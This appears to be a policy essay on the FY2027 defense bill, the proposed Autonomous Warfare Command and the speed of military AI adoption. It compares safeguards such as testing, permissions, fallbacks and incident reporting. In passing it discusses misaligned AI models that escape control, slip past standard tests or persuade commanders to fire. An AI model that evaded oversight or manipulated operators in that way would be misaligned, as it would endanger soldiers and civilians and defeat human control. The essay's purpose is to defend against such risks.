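Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate version of the 2027 defense policy bill on 14 July because of the war with Iran and the bill's total cost, not because of AI, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House passed its version on 22 July. The two chambers had not agreed on a final version by October, and it is unclear how close they were by early December. Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly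 Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. If the current Congress doesn't finish the bill before its term ends in early January, the new Congress will have to start again.

The Pentagon may not follow a new law promptly. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate draft restricts officials' travel until they meet certain objectives. Such penalties give a senior official a personal reason to finish an overdue report.

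### Who would test for the new command

Congress also has to decide how much independence to give Autonomous Warfare Command. Hegseth wants a path to the command by 1 October 2027. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can establish it without a new law, as long as he notifies Congress within 60 days. The Senate would have to confirm its commander.

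The Senate draft would authorise a similar command with its own budget line, career fields and authority over operational testing. The testing authority would give the people who want a weapon quickly a legal role in judging whether it is ready.

Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the preparations, wrote in October that they would use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to expand and which to cut (MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*). They also promised not to declare systems ready on paper. These tests are a better standard than a vendor's demonstration, but combat performance has a serious gap because it shows what a weapon usually does and may reveal a rare fault only when that fault kills someone. West and Strasiser also want each regional commander to choose a different mix of systems, which could keep one faulty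 product from disabling the whole force.

By December the planning had led to an internal memo with near-term deadlines (Vincent). The Army is moving sooner. In October its acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered it to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and supply boats by fiscal 2028.

### Talks with other governments

No treaty specifically limits autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any country can block an agreement because decisions need consensus. In September 2026 they agreed on basic elements for a definition, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, and were due to consider next steps at a conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. A shared definition would let governments negotiate about the same weapons, but it wouldn't require any country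 to give them up.

After a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported. China calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The incident channel may be more useful than the dialogue, because it could help Washington explain a mistaken drone attack before Beijing retaliated. The explanation would work only if Chinese leaders believed it, which might depend on the United States immediately stopping its other drones.

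### The case for speed

Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September on defences against drones tells commanders to weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of using a system (ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). Officials who refuse a request must sign an explanation. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Lawyers should finish most weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need.

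The danger that Hegseth describes is real. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. If a system that could have stopped it had been held in a warehouse while two offices repeated the same test, those deaths would have resulted from caution. Such harm is easy to miss because investigators don't write reports on weapons that were never delivered.

Rivals' use of AI weapons also gives the United States a reason to hurry. In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. A New York Times investigation, summarised by Outlook India, reported that operators directed the drone towards the station and AI then selected the specific target. The wreckage contained a commercial Nvidia computer. Any country can buy such parts, so American restraint alone would not keep autonomous weapons off the battlefield. Senator Mike Rounds,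 a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy discussion has to include what adversaries are doing.

Early use can also make later use safer. A unit that tries an AI agent on real work in peacetime may learn where it fails while mistakes do less harm. If the Pentagon waited until a war began, commanders under attack would probably adopt AI anyway, with less testing and no experienced operators, so a cautious policy today could lead to reckless deployment later. The Senate Appropriations Committee makes a related complaint in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, that the military is slow to buy new technology and to learn from modern battlefields.

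This last argument is the most convincing, because it concerns safety as well as power. It supports early use on a small scale, with people recording what goes wrong. It is a much weaker case for connecting a new model to every headquarters within 30 days, because that pace leaves units too little time to study their mistakes and learn from them.

### The case for restraint

People with military experience make some of the strongest arguments for going slower. Gallego, who fought in Iraq as a Marine, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump ordered the new directive. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on friendly forces and civilians. He added that after such an attack, an ally might refuse to let the United States use its bases or airspace. An enemy who understood this could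 try to trick a hastily fielded weapon into attacking friendly forces or civilians.

Serving officers have urged caution too. General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators in 2017 that he did not think it reasonable to put robots in charge of taking human lives. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on his Ranger platoon's 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan to argue for human judgment in the use of autonomous weapons. People also shoot the wrong targets, but experience of such mistakes can teach a soldier which signs of trouble to look for. A new system's operators won't yet have that experience.

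The threat from rivals doesn't justify every shortcut. If China rushed an unreliable system into service, Chinese troops might be among the first people it harmed, and the United States would gain little by copying that mistake. A misaligned AI that escaped control could endanger both countries, whichever deployed it. The argument for matching a rival's speed is therefore stronger when fast deployment produces weapons that work than when it mainly produces more weapons.

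Dependence makes some mistakes hard to undo. A unit can return a faulty jammer to its maker, but months after ordering Claude removed, the Pentagon still could not say it had stopped all use of the model. The best time to test a system that many offices will rely on is before they build their work around it. Advocates of speed can reply that nobody knows in advance which systems will become essential. That is a good reason to review access as use grows instead of relying on one approval at the start.

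Each side is right in some cases, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a new defence against drones would save two soldiers a month, and six more months of testing would cut the chance of a disastrous fault from 15% to 5%. The delay would lead to 12 more deaths. If the fault would kill 100 people, testing would save ten lives on average, so the Pentagon should field the system now. If the fault would kill 1,000, testing would save 100, so the Pentagon should wait. Real decisions involve the same trade-off. A jammer that protects one base can do far less damage than a model shared by every command, so a single deadline for both makes little sense.

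Hegseth's September memorandum comes close to this approach by allowing interim approvals where tests point to a low or manageable risk. Its main weakness is that, as reported, it requires a signed explanation for a refusal but not for an approval, so an official who has doubts will find it easier to approve. The Pentagon could correct this by asking for a short written reason in both cases.

### Comparing the proposals

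Five proposals come up repeatedly in the debate, and they act on different parts of the risk.

| Proposal | Chance it mainly lowers | Main cost | Place in US policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | That a misaligned or faulty system enters service | Delay, and scarce experts | Required for major weapons, but the test office has shrunk |
| Separate permissions | That the system has means | Less useful AI, and more work for administrators | Part of "zero trust", which the Pentagon has only begun to adopt |
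| Limits on autonomy | That the system has means through weapons | Slower reactions, and drones that fail when jammed | Review under Directive 3000.09, and a nuclear ban in the Senate draft |
| Tested fallbacks | That nobody stops the system | Staff time, and lower output on practice days | Not required by the directive or NSPM-11 |
| Incident reporting | None at first, then all three | Staff time, embarrassment and possible leaks | In both chambers' bills for fiscal 2027 |

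The earlier example of heavy reliance allows a rough comparison of safeguards. It assumed a 1% chance that a misaligned system is in place, a 50% chance that it has the means to do harm, and a 40% chance that nobody stops it, for a combined risk of 0.2%. Independent testing that catches half of misaligned systems would cut the risk to 0.1%, as would practised fallbacks that halve the chance that nobody stops the system. Separate permissions that reduce the chance that it has the means from 50% to 10% would cut the risk to 0.04%. Permissions and fallbacks together would cut it to 0.02%, the figure for light reliance, even though the armed force would still use the same model.

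One reason to favour permissions is that they don't depend on spotting misaligned models, which the standard tests have recently failed to do. That is a better reason than the invented numbers, which shouldn't decide the ranking. Independent testing has a much better record against ordinary errors, which are also far more common. An armed force that had to choose between permissions and independent testing would give up protection against one danger to reduce the other.

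Restricting permissions carries risks that the arithmetic leaves out. Missing links between systems contributed to the deaths in the Tornado and in Minab, so a rule that simply blocked connections could kill people. Information should flow widely, but few systems should be allowed to act on it. For example, a planning agent might read every fuel record in a theatre but have no power to send a truck.

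Limits on autonomy work best where a few minutes' delay does little harm. Requiring a person to approve each attack on a building, for example, would do much less harm than requiring approval to intercept each incoming missile. These limits don't cover advice, so a misaligned model that can't fire a weapon might still persuade a commander to fire one.

Fallbacks help against a misaligned model, an enemy cyberattack, a vendor's bankruptcy or a cut cable, so their benefits don't depend on any theory about AI. They also make it easier for an officer to stop a system on a mild suspicion, since stopping it causes less disruption. But they need money every month, and their benefit may never be visible. This makes the days spent practicing with them an easy target for budget cuts, because few people will defend them.

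Incident reporting is probably the cheapest of the five, but its value depends on whether people report. Civil aviation offers a model. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots can describe their own mistakes, and the aviation regulator usually doesn't penalise those who promptly report an unintentional violation. NASA can then warn other crews about a confusing runway or a badly designed display before it causes a crash. Military reports would need more secrecy, because an enemy could use a list of known faults, but the people who file them would need the same protection. If a captain approved an agent's plan to send fuel to the wrong base and caught the error an hour later, they would be unlikely to report it if doing so could end their career.
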